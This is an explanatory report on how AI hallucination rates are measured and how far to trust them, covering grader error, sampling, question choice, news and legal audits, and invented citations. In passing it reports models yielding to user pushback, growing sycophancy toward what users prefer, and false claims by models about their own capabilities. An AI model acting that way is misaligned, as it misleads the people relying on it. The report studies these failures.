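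In the fields that required citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply appeared again later, so the models were partly building on their own mistakes. In programming the rate fell, probably because conversations moved from broad requests to narrow ones, such as fixing a single function.

Letting a model reason before answering sometimes reduced hallucination. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% with a little, then rose to 33.5% at medium effort and fell to 25.7% at high effort. Opus 4.5's rate barely changed between low and high effort. Models that reasoned more also tended to make more claims and cite more sources, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

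HalluHard's grader also makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking just over 120 claims from ten replies to research questions, and agreed with each other on content 92.5% of the time. The grader agreed with their consensus 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. Reading full texts evidently helps, though the sample is small and comes from one field.

HalluHard measures only precision, so a model can get a better score by writing less and keeping to a few safe claims. Fan and colleagues suggest that checking the same number of claims from each reply prevents this, but a random sample of five claims has the same expected error rate as the whole reply.

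In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, the models were more likely to abstain on invented artworks and papers than on real but obscure ones. The researchers suspect that obscure works appear in the training data just enough to prompt a guess. If so, a test using only invented items would understate how often these models guess about real ones.

A claim can also pass both of HalluHard's checks and still be false if its source is false. In February 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking chatbots about the false stories it was investigating, and it recorded 39 major errors in five months. When asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities, a Gemini model correctly replied that there were no such reports. It then falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to the kind of fake news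 articles that Full Fact regularly debunks.

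## How much confidence a reported rate deserves

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI published a launch post for GPT-6 Astra that reported hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. By 5:20 that afternoon, the post had changed the rates to 2% and 9.4%. By the next evening, the original figures were back. Forlini (2026) traced the changes through archived copies of the page in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, written for *Fortune*.

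A measured hallucination rate can change when the model doesn't, as presumably happened when Astra appeared to become twice as accurate in an afternoon and then worse again overnight. The grader makes mistakes, the test has a limited number of questions, and the result depends on which questions the testers chose and the conditions they set for answering them.

### Mistakes by the grader

Suppose an assistant answers 5% of questions wrongly, and a grader flags 90% of the wrong answers but also 5% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are wrong, and the grader flags 45 of those plus, on average, 47.5 of the 950 right ones. The reported error rate is therefore 9.25%, nearly twice the true rate, and more than half of the flagged answers are right.

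Anyone who knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake can undo this. Let *e* be the true error rate, *s* the share of wrong answers that the grader catches, and *f* the share of right answers that it flags. The reported rate is

r = s·e + f(1 − e)

Subtracting *f* from both sides gives r − f = e(s − f), so

e = (r − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this is (9.25% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 5%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied it to model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). The formula works only if the grader flags a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones.

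With these numbers, the grader overstates any true error rate below one third and understates any above it. An assistant that made no errors would still have a reported rate of 5%. The grader also makes improvements look smaller. If a developer cut the true rate from 5% to 1%, the reported rate would fall only from 9.25% to 5.85%, a reduction of just over a third instead of four fifths.

In practice nobody knows *s* and *f* exactly. Evaluators have to estimate them by having people mark a sample of answers that the grader has also marked, and this adds uncertainty of its own. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate, which in the notation used here is approximately

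[ r(1 − r)/n + e²·s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − e)²·f(1 − f)/m₂ ] / (s − f)²

where *n* is the number of answers in the test, and people have checked *m₁* wrong answers and *m₂* right ones. The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of this. With 1,000 test answers and 100 checked answers of each kind, it comes to 5.2 percentage points, so the corrected rate of 5% could be anything from zero to about 10%.

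Adding more test questions barely narrows the margin, which would still be 4.8 points with a million of them. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from *f*, the rate at which the grader flags right answers. Most answers are right, so a small change in *f* changes the result a great deal. If people checked 1,000 right answers instead of 100, the margin would halve to 2.6 points. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten answers of each kind and using the results to decide where further checks would help most.

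Real graders can be much less accurate than the one in the example. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had a person mark 900 answers from three small open models, then compared those marks with the results of several automatic methods, including seven LLM graders. A second person marked 300 of the answers and agreed closely with the first, with a kappa of 0.81 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The automatic methods agreed with the first person much less.

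Much of the trouble came from the graders' instructions. Some prompts told the grader to flag anything the reference answer didn't support, and others told it to flag only contradictions and false specific claims. Suppose the reference answer is "Dodoma" and the assistant replies that the capital of Tanzania is Dodoma, which replaced Dar es Salaam in 1974. The extra detail is true, but a grader under the first instruction will call it a hallucination. When methods that checked for support disagreed with the person, they had mostly flagged answers the person accepted.

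Asking graders whether details were factually correct, rather than whether they were supported, brought their marks closer to the human annotator's for most combinations of grader and model. The graders included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and Valjakka and colleagues found that a grader's capability did not by itself determine how biased it was. The answers came from 2024 models. Newer assistants may add fewer false details, but more of the details they add would then be true, and a badly instructed grader could still flag those.

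This also makes it risky to apply a correction worked out on one assistant to another. Suppose assistants A and B both have a true error rate of 5%, but B adds more true details, so the grader wrongly flags 8% of B's right answers, compared with 5% of A's. B's reported rate is then 12.1%. Correcting it with A's figures gives 8.4%, which makes B look much less accurate than A even though the two are equally accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises evaluators to justify any shared correction and to publish the grader's accuracy on each model, with confidence intervals. It also warns that when two models are nearly tied, a modest remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead.

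Developers sometimes publish only an overall agreement rate, which isn't enough for the correction because it combines missed errors with false alarms. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported in the system card (a document describing the model's tests and safeguards) that people agreed with the grader on 75% of claims. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. That is plausible, given how many errors crowd workers missed in the experiments described earlier.

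The 75% agreement rate probably doesn't apply to typical claims, though. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, in the same card, shows that the grader flagged between 4.5% and 12.9% of claims, depending on which of four models made them. For people to disagree with the grader on a quarter of such claims, they would have had to flag at least 12% themselves, and hardly any of the same ones. More likely, they checked a sample with an unusually high share of doubtful claims. OpenAI doesn't explain in the card how it chose the sample, so outsiders can't use the agreement rate to correct the published rates.

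### Too few questions

Even a perfect grader leaves the luck of which questions happened to be in the test. If a test of *n* independent questions finds an error rate *e*, the usual 95% confidence interval is

e ± 1.96 × √( e(1 − e)/n )

An interval calculated this way will contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. The table shows the interval for a measured rate of 4.2%.

| Questions | Wrong answers | 95% confidence interval |
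|---|---|---|
| 500 | 21 | 2.4% to 6.0% |
| 1,000 | 42 | 3.0% to 5.4% |
| 5,000 | 210 | 3.6% to 4.8% |

To halve the width of the interval, a developer needs four times as many questions.

The formula breaks down when a test finds no errors at all, because it then gives an interval of zero width. A better method is to ask how high the true rate could be without making a clean result very unlikely. The chance of *n* right answers in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − e) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small rates, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so

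e ≈ 3/n

If a test finds no errors in n answers, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the true error rate at about 3/n. After 300 answers without an error, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take 3,000 answers without an error. If the grader catches only 90% of errors and finds none in 300 answers, the upper bound rises to about 1.1%.

All of this assumes independent trials, but claims from the same answer are not independent. A standard adjustment divides the number of claims by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where *k* is the number of claims in each answer and ρ is the correlation between them. With 30 claims per answer and a modest correlation of 0.1, 300 claims from ten answers provide only as much information as about 77 independent ones. If all 300 were correct, the true error rate could still be nearly 4%.

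### How the questions were chosen

Adding more questions of the same kind to a test does not correct a biased choice of questions. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, hallucination rates varied more between question sets than between models. The same three models hallucinated in 72% of their answers to HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and in 30% of their answers to the trivia questions in TriviaQA. The best and worst models differed much less, with rates of 38% and 51%.

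Developers often choose difficult questions because easy ones no longer separate good models from very good ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. The test measures how often the new model makes any factual error and how often it repeats the one the user flagged. OpenAI warns that these conversations are especially prone to hallucination and that the rates will be much higher than in ordinary use.

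Choosing questions this way can also distort comparisons between models, a problem the card's hallucination section doesn't mention. Suppose an old model and a new one each get 10% of everyday questions wrong, and half of the questions each gets wrong are also ones the other gets wrong. A tester collects 100 questions that the old model got wrong and gives them to both. If the old model's answers are stable, it will get nearly all of them wrong again, while the new one will get about 50 wrong. The new model will appear to make about half as many errors, even though both have the same error rate on everyday questions.

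The effect on the comparison between Astra and Sol depends on how many of the flagged conversations came from Sol. If few did, the distortion would be small. OpenAI does acknowledge the problem in its section on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), where it says it expected earlier models to do badly because attackers had designed the prompts to defeat them.

Leaked questions make the reported error rate too low. If a fifth of the questions are in the training data and the assistant gets all of those right, a true error rate of 10% will appear as 8%. Questions can also become less useful without leaking, as models improve and nearly all of the models answer them correctly. Replacing such questions makes scores worse again, as happened to most models when Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience.

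Comparing scores on published and secret questions can help detect leaks. Artificial Analysis did this for 86 models when it launched the revised test in October 2026, and the average net scores on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points. Since the comparison dates from the launch, it may mainly show that the two sets are equally hard. A gap that opened later would then point to a leak.

Another way is to write new questions. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the software flaws in ExploitBench, a hacking test, so it built a new version from flaws found in the previous three months. Astra scored 100% on the old test and 39% on the new one, and Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. These falls are too large to ignore, but they don't measure how much seeing the old flaws raised the original scores, because the new test has only 20 flaws and OpenAI notes that some of them may be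 impossible to exploit fully.

### Search, effort and wording

The GPT-5 system card shows how widely one model's error rates can vary. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations with web search, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong. Without search, it answered 40% of the difficult short questions in SimpleQA incorrectly. The tests differ in their questions, unit of measurement and access to search, so neither rate can be used in place of the other.

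Search probably accounts for some of the gap. In a news report reposted by Human Progress, the researcher Akari Asai says that without internet access, GPT-5 fabricated or muddled half as many scientific citations as GPT-4o did, but still got 39% of them wrong. If a developer reports only results with search, the model will look more reliable than it is for customers who use it without search.

Reasoning effort also affects a reported rate, and developers don't always use the same setting. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it runs capability tests at the highest reasoning settings and safety evaluations at the lowest, because the lowest settings cover most real use. According to the launch post for Astra, scores are "the maximum at any effort", which for a hallucination rate presumably means the lowest rate.

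Picking the best of several results makes a model look more accurate than it is, even when the settings tested make no difference. Suppose an assistant's true error rate is 4% at each of five effort settings. The developer tests each setting on a separate set of 500 questions and publishes the lowest rate. By luck alone, the published figure will average about 3%.

Prompt wording can also change a score, as it did for Grok 4 when Kalai and colleagues stated the penalty for wrong answers.

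Even a developer's own figures for the same model may differ between documents. The GPT-5 card reported that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong and 4.8% of its responses contained a major error. According to the news site Aigazine, the later card for GPT-5.2 gave the same model rates of 1.1% for claims and 7.3% for responses. If that report is accurate, the rate for claims fell by about three-quarters and the rate for responses rose by about half. The conversations, the grader or the definition of an error may have changed. The model may have changed too, since OpenAI cautions in the Astra card that comparison figures may come from later versions of earlier models.

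### Astra's changing figure

OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. It said it had corrected the post so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the performance users could get. Forlini also quotes Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI. Chen wasn't surprised, and said these details are often still changing in the last days before a launch.

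This explanation is reasonable, but noise of a few percentage points is a serious problem for a rate of 2% or 4%. Sol hallucinated about three times as often as Astra in the original figures, and nearly five times as often in the temporary ones. Astra did better in both versions, by 8.0 points in the original and 7.4 in the temporary one. A reader could safely conclude that Astra beat Sol on this test, but not by what factor.

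Chance alone could explain the change if the test had few enough items. If OpenAI ran it on two separate sets of about 475 items or fewer each, a fall from 4.2% to 2% would be within normal sampling error. Sol's fall from 12.2% to 9.4% would be too, with up to about 940 items per set. With several thousand items, chance would be a poor explanation for either fall, and the set-up must have differed between runs. These thresholds would be lower if both runs used the same items. Both rates later returned to exactly their earlier values, which suggests that OpenAI restored its original results rather than testing a third time.

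Nobody outside OpenAI can say anything more definite than these conditional statements. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card had "barely any details" about the internal hallucination test and didn't include the number of items. They also said that a company can quickly rerun evaluations under different conditions and that better numbers help its marketing. There is no proof that OpenAI did this to make Astra look better. Some of its other changes that week improved the scores of Anthropic's models, and it soon withdrew the more favorable hallucination rate.

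The figure may not measure factual accuracy. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the "internal hallucination benchmark" in a table of alignment tests, next to tests of whether models get around restrictions. The post's alignment section describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation", which tests for misleading claims by a model about its own capabilities, and reports that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe what it could do. The benchmark rates, 12.2% and 4.2%, differ by about the same factor (2.9). If the benchmark and the evaluation are the same test, the rate counts replies such as a false claim to have access to a user's calendar, and doesn't measure how often Astra gets a date or a dosage wrong.

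OpenAI did explain the change in another number, Sol's score on the new hacking test, which had moved between 5.5% and 11.5%. In a footnote, it attributed the lower score to a step limit that customers would not face. No footnote explains the change in the hallucination rate. Chen would like companies that revise a published score to routinely report what they changed in the test.

### What system cards disclose

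OpenAI disclosed more about its hallucination tests in 2025 than in 2026. The table compares the hallucination sections of two of its system cards.

| | GPT-5 (August 2025) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Typical ChatGPT conversations, two public sets of prompts for long answers, and SimpleQA | ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged an error |
| What counts as an error | Wrong claims, responses with a major error, wrong short answers | Responses with any error, and repeats of the flagged error |
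| Web search | On for conversations, on and off for long answers, off for SimpleQA | Not stated |
| Grader | A model with web access, checked against people, with some grading prompts published | Not described |
| Margin of error | Not stated | Not stated |

The contents page of the GPT-5.6 card, which OpenAI published between these two, also lists a single hallucination test, on conversations flagged by users. Without the public question sets, outsiders can no longer repeat any of the tests in that section. The change is sensible in one respect, because real conversations in which a model misled someone are better for finding remaining weaknesses than a public test that everyone has trained their models for, but a company could report results from both kinds of test.

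In the Astra card, OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for the results of its fixed jailbreak tests. For example, GPT-5.5 Thinking resisted 57.0% of one set of hacking prompts, with an interval from 51.9% to 62.1%. A reader can calculate from that interval that the sample was roughly 360 prompts. The text on hallucinations, however, gives neither an interval nor the number of conversations.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes separate tests for hallucinations about facts and about the input. The card also covers whether the model accepts a false premise or gives way when a user pushes back. Separating these tests avoids the confusion over what Astra's 4.2% refers to. OpenAI's card includes some comparable tests, such as whether a model admits that its search tool isn't working, but classes them as tests of deception.

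These internal results can't be used to compare companies, because each developer chooses its own questions and grader. The launch post also gives no scores for Claude or Gemini on the hallucination benchmark. Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview beat earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty may well be right, but it doesn't show how Claude compares with ChatGPT.

The Astra card has a dated change log, which is better than silently replacing numbers. On 22 September, OpenAI recorded there that it had revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical tests, because the earlier runs were misconfigured. The card now gives 64.7 for the professional version of the test, while the launch post three weeks earlier gave 63.4. Because of the log, readers can tell that the score rose because of the correction and not because the model improved.

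## Whether test results carry over to real use

A developer can measure a hallucination rate correctly and still learn little about what users will experience. Most tests use each question once, in one wording. Users ask the same question in many wordings, over months and in different countries, and some include a wrong name or date.

### Reliability and average accuracy

An assistant is reliable for a task if its error rate stays low across the task's questions, however they are worded, whenever they are asked and whoever asks them. The task must be stated because an assistant may be reliable at summarising contracts but unreliable at citing case law. Very different patterns of error can produce the same average accuracy on a test.

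Suppose two assistants both score 97% on a test of 100 questions. The first always gets the same three questions wrong. The second has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly each time it is asked. If testers ask each question ten times, the first assistant will get 97 questions right all ten times, but the second will get only about 74 right all ten times, because 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74. Asking each question twice and comparing the answers would expose many of the second assistant's errors but none of the first's.

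Errors can also be concentrated in one group of users. Scotland has about 8% of the UK's population. If a rule is different only in Scotland, and an assistant gives everyone the rule for the rest of the UK, it will be right for about 92% of UK users and wrong for all those in Scotland.

### Asking the same question again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently 18 models answer questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions come in families of four close variants, and the models answered each one repeatedly.

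On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. To pass a family of question variants, a model had to answer every variant correctly on repeated tries. The same five models passed 86% of families on average, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Each of them answered correctly at least once in every family, so their failures came mostly from inconsistency rather than inability.

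The exam is a poor guide to everyday error rates. Each family starts from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries, which excludes questions that all five got right every time. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and errors such as miscounting mugs are different from factual errors such as inventing a date. But any test that asks each question only once could hide a similar gap.

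*EarthRecord* (2026) shows how the gap can affect a comparison between models. It has 226 questions about how land has changed, based on four decades of satellite images, and each model answered them three times. The last column of the table gives the average accuracy over the three runs, calculated from the other figures in the paper.

| Model | Right every time | Right once or twice | Never right | Average accuracy |
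|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 193 | 13 | 20 | 88.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 183 | 28 | 15 | 86.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 184 | 11 | 31 | 83.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42 | 100 | 84 | 40.4% |

Sonnet 5.5 had a higher average score than GPT-6.1 Sol, but Sol was right every time on one more question than Sonnet. Sol was also wrong every time on twice as many questions as Sonnet, so consistency is only useful in a model that is usually right.

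A single run can also hide a difference between two models. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), the confidence intervals for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol overlapped after the first run on 25 problems. Over repeated runs, Astra solved all 25 every time, while there were only 16 that Sol solved every time.

Answers can also go out of date, which only testing over a longer period can show. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published by the charity Full Fact in October 2026, tested leading chatbots with the same questions every day for ten weeks. The subjects ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact staff then marked the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand, checking factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, whether the information was current, consistency, and balance on questions that matter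 to democracy.

Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central false claim behind any of the more sensitive questions. But the models sometimes gave outdated information as current, or missed a change in a policy or a figure. Where rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, several models gave one nation's rule as if it applied to all four. Models were also clearly inconsistent in a few cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer.

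Twenty-two questions are too few to give an overall error rate, however many times someone asks them. But a single-day test would probably have missed some of these failures.

Other British tests have found similar problems. The consumer group Which? gave chatbots accuracy scores of 58% to 67% on questions about money. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. The Open Data Institute, which built a benchmark of questions about UK public services, reported that the answers were highly inconsistent.

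### Audits of news answers

News is a demanding test because the right answer can change overnight. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is an audit by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. All four assistants could search the web. The questions, such as "Who is the Pope?", came from real searches by audiences, and each prompt included a request to use the broadcaster's reporting where possible.

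271 journalists marked 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They looked for problems with accuracy, sources, context, and the line between opinion and fact, and for opinions wrongly attributed to the broadcaster. They called an inaccuracy "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader.

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, but this figure includes problems other than hallucination. The most common problem was sourcing, at 31%, which includes true statements with no source. Significant inaccuracies appeared in 20% of the answers. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, by far the most of the four assistants, mainly because of its sourcing. The rate of significant inaccuracies was similar for all four, between 18% and 22%. Copilot told a Dutch broadcaster that Francis was the current pope and, in the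 same answer, that he had died in April. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had a significant problem with the quotations, some of which were apparently invented.

The rates depended heavily on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 47% of those about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. Since every broadcaster used the same 30 questions, a different set could have changed the overall rate substantially. The project teams rechecked every significant problem the journalists reported, which should have removed false alarms. They don't describe a similar search for problems the journalists missed, so the true rate may be higher.

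The BBC had run a smaller audit six months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in the BBC's sample with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, too large a drop to be chance alone. The share with significant inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%, but with 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, that could easily be chance. The BBC also switched from paid to free versions of three assistants and chose the later questions further in advance, so fewer concerned fast-moving stories.

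A newer audit used a stricter answer key. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions. Researchers wrote the questions over two weeks in February 2026, using same-day reports from six regional BBC services. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 95.6% correct, and about 12% of all 12,600 answers were wrong.

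Accuracy again differed between users in a way the average doesn't show. It was between 88.9% and 91.3% for five of the services but only 79.3% for the Hindi one. The researchers attribute this to search rather than to poor Hindi. When a chatbot couldn't find the Hindi article, it often answered from an English page on the same broad subject. For example, BBC Hindi had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners, and a chatbot answered 10%, based on an English-language industry site. That counted as an error because answers were graded against the BBC's article, but this doesn't establish which figure is right.

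Multiple choice also makes the task easier. Accuracy was 16 to 17 points lower when the chatbots had to write their own answers. It fell much further when the researchers added a small falsehood to the question, such as a statement attributed to the wrong person. People who half remember a story often ask questions like these. Four leading models that had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions scored 70% (Grok 4), 55% (Gemini 3 Pro), 46% (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) and 19% (GPT-5) on the altered ones. Gemini detected 80% of the falsehoods, so it often gave a wrong final answer even after detecting one.

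Two other audits found higher failure rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI put over 3,100 questions to four chatbots and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in a test based on ten false stories then circulating online.

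These four audits found failure rates of about 12%, 20%, 28% and 36% on news. The rates don't conflict, because a multiple-choice question about a BBC article is far easier than a question about a hoax, and an answer of several paragraphs has more room for error than a single choice. None of the audits sampled questions in proportion to how often people ask them, so none gives the error rate that an ordinary reader of AI-written news would encounter.

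Good results may not last either. According to the news site The Decoder, Perplexity rejected every false claim in NewsGuard's August 2024 test, but a year later it repeated false claims almost half the time.

### Legal research and court filings

In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six cases ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge in the case, *Mata v. Avianca*, fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

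Legal publishers responded with research tools that retrieve real cases before answering. LexisNexis guaranteed "hallucination-free" legal citations, and Thomson Reuters said its approach avoided hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) reported the first preregistered test of such tools, meaning that the researchers recorded their plan before collecting the results. The tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, but Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

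Those products have had more than two years to improve, so the rates describe them only as they were when tested. The test also didn't measure how many of the errors a lawyer would have caught before filing. It did show that the sellers' assurances were wrong at the time, which outsiders could hardly have established without testing the products.

Court records give evidence from actual use. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It excludes mere allegations, apart from a few cases he includes at his discretion. He had found 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but over 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

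AI errors in court filings include more than invented citations. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes an analysis of 3,609 errors in US cases. About 53% were invented citations, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases and 20% were false quotations.

The count can't be converted to a rate, because nobody knows how many court filings people have prepared with AI. The 2,334 cases would be 2.3% of 100,000 such filings, but 0.02% of ten million. The count is also incomplete, since a false citation gets into the database only if a judge notices it and writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision.

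Even the trend is unclear. Charlotin recorded 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, and he mostly credits better models and tools for the decline. But he seems to find some cases long after courts decide them. If decisions came at an even pace through the second quarter, his later figures imply that courts had decided about 1,630 cases by 17 May, when his database listed only 1,455. The counts for the most recent quarters may therefore still rise.

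The number of filings written with AI has probably been growing at the same time. *Pro Se Automation*, a study of about 4.6 million US federal civil cases, found that the share brought without a lawyer rose sharply from about 11%. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* reports from the same research that one in five complaints now contains AI-generated text. If the number of bad filings is level or falling while AI use is growing, the share of AI-assisted filings that are bad must be falling, unless judges have become less likely to notice or mention the errors.

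Charlotin concludes that hallucinations are not a major problem in the courts: "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." That is a fair reading of his numbers, but they mostly cover errors that are easy to prove. Hicks describes a test of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. Checking that a cited case exists would catch none of these errors, and a judge might miss them too.

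### Invented references in scientific papers

Researchers can calculate how often scientific papers contain fabricated references because they can count every reference, not only the ones someone complained about. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University checked 21.6 million references in 500,000 papers from January 2023 to March 2026. The team found 1,135 suspect references in 619 papers, according to *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026) on the Polish technology site Spider's Web. Two experts examined 400 of these references and confirmed that 85.8% were fictitious. The share of papers with a suspect reference rose from about one in 1,600 in 2023 to one in 435 in early 2026.

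*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, many of them preprints, and conservatively estimated 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone. Even if all 111 million references had dated from 2025, that would be one in about 755, a much higher rate than the one suspect reference in about 19,000 that Topaz's team found.

Much of the difference is probably due to method. Topaz's team checked only references with a DOI, the digital identifier that publishers give to papers, by comparing the cited title with the DOI's record. This check would have missed any invented reference without a DOI. The audits also covered different fields and periods. A known denominator helps a lot, but the result still depends on which errors the method can detect.

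The audits measure what reaches readers after any checking by authors and journals. Neither rate measures how often an assistant invents a reference when asked for one. Authors will have removed many invented references before publication, most of the references in these papers presumably came from people, and not every false one came from AI.

Laboratory tests and field data can show opposite trends. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, first reported by *Nature*, that repeated experiments on 50 known quirks of language models, using 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newest models almost never attributed information to academic sources that don't exist. Yet invented references in published papers have become more common. Topaz suggests that more people are using language models, and that some are using old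 ones. A test of the latest model does not measure how often references are invented when an author relies on a two-year-old free model, and papers written with older models may take months to appear.

### Do search and stronger models make tests of recall irrelevant?

One could argue that tests of recall such as SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience hardly matter now that assistants can look things up and newer models make fewer mistakes. The Stanford audit supports part of this argument. Chatbots that found the right article almost always took the right answer from it, and over 70% of the errors came from finding nothing relevant or answering from a different source. Better memory would not have supplied the details of an article the BBC had published that day.

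The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* makes a similar point. Researchers asked models to judge claims and found that reasoning and ordinary web search were not enough for them to do this reliably. When the researchers supplied relevant summaries from a database of articles by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, the best set-up scored 0.90 out of 1, compared with 0.27 without them. The summaries gave the models a large advantage that they would not have on a new question, because a professional had often already checked the claim and the model only had to read the result.

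The evidence supports testing assistants with search when people will use them with search, but not assuming that search eliminates errors. All the assistants in the EBU audit could search, and one in five of their answers was significantly inaccurate. On HalluHard, the best model with search still failed on about 30% of the claims and replies checked. Search also gives an assistant access to false pages, as Full Fact found when Gemini linked to fake news about the royal family.

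Search may even remove a useful safeguard by making assistants less likely to decline questions. The EBU cites a NewsGuard finding that chatbots declined to answer 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had started searching the web in real time. In the EBU's own audit, assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. An assistant that used to say it didn't know about a recent event will now usually answer, whether or not the pages it found are reliable.

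Recall tests still matter because many businesses run models without web access, so their customers get answers from the model's memory. Even with web access, an assistant that decides when to search has to recognise when it doesn't know the answer. Some models guess at nearly everything they don't know on AA-Omniscience, and they may also be too ready to answer without searching. Confirming this would take a test that records both when a model chooses to search and whether its answer is right.

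Stronger models clearly help. In the analysis of 50 quirks, nearly half had mostly disappeared from newer models, on average about 16 months after researchers first described them. Old examples of hallucination are therefore weak evidence about a current assistant. But three of the quirks had become stronger, including the tendency to approve of whatever the user prefers. A model that knows more but is more inclined to agree could do better on SimpleQA and worse with a user who has the facts wrong.

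## What to measure before calling an assistant reliable

Evaluators can test a claim that an assistant is reliable only if the claim specifies the task, the users, the tools the assistant may use and the error rate those users can tolerate. For example, they could test the claim that when UK adults ask in English about the main welfare benefits, and the assistant can search the official guidance, fewer than one in 200 answers contains an error that could cost them money they are entitled to.

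The wording of a reliability claim determines which evidence counts. Results without web search are irrelevant to a claim about an assistant that uses it, and good results in English don't show that the assistant is reliable in Welsh. A low average error rate isn't enough, because it doesn't show how many of the errors are serious.

Deciding what error rate to tolerate requires a judgment about harm. If the assistant answers 10,000 questions a month, an error rate of one in 200 means that up to 50 people a month get advice that could cost them money. That may still be better than an unanswered phone, but it is probably worse than an experienced adviser. The best way to check the comparison with advisers would be to give them the same questions and mark their answers too.

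### One test for each way of failing

Calling an assistant reliable requires an evaluation suite, a set of tests reported together, because no single test covers reliability.

| Test | What it detects that the others miss |
|---|---|
| Short questions in the field, abstention allowed | Whether the assistant guesses when it doesn't know |
| Long answers checked claim by claim | Errors in details the user didn't ask about |
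| Answers bound to a supplied document | Misreading, as distinct from finding the wrong page |
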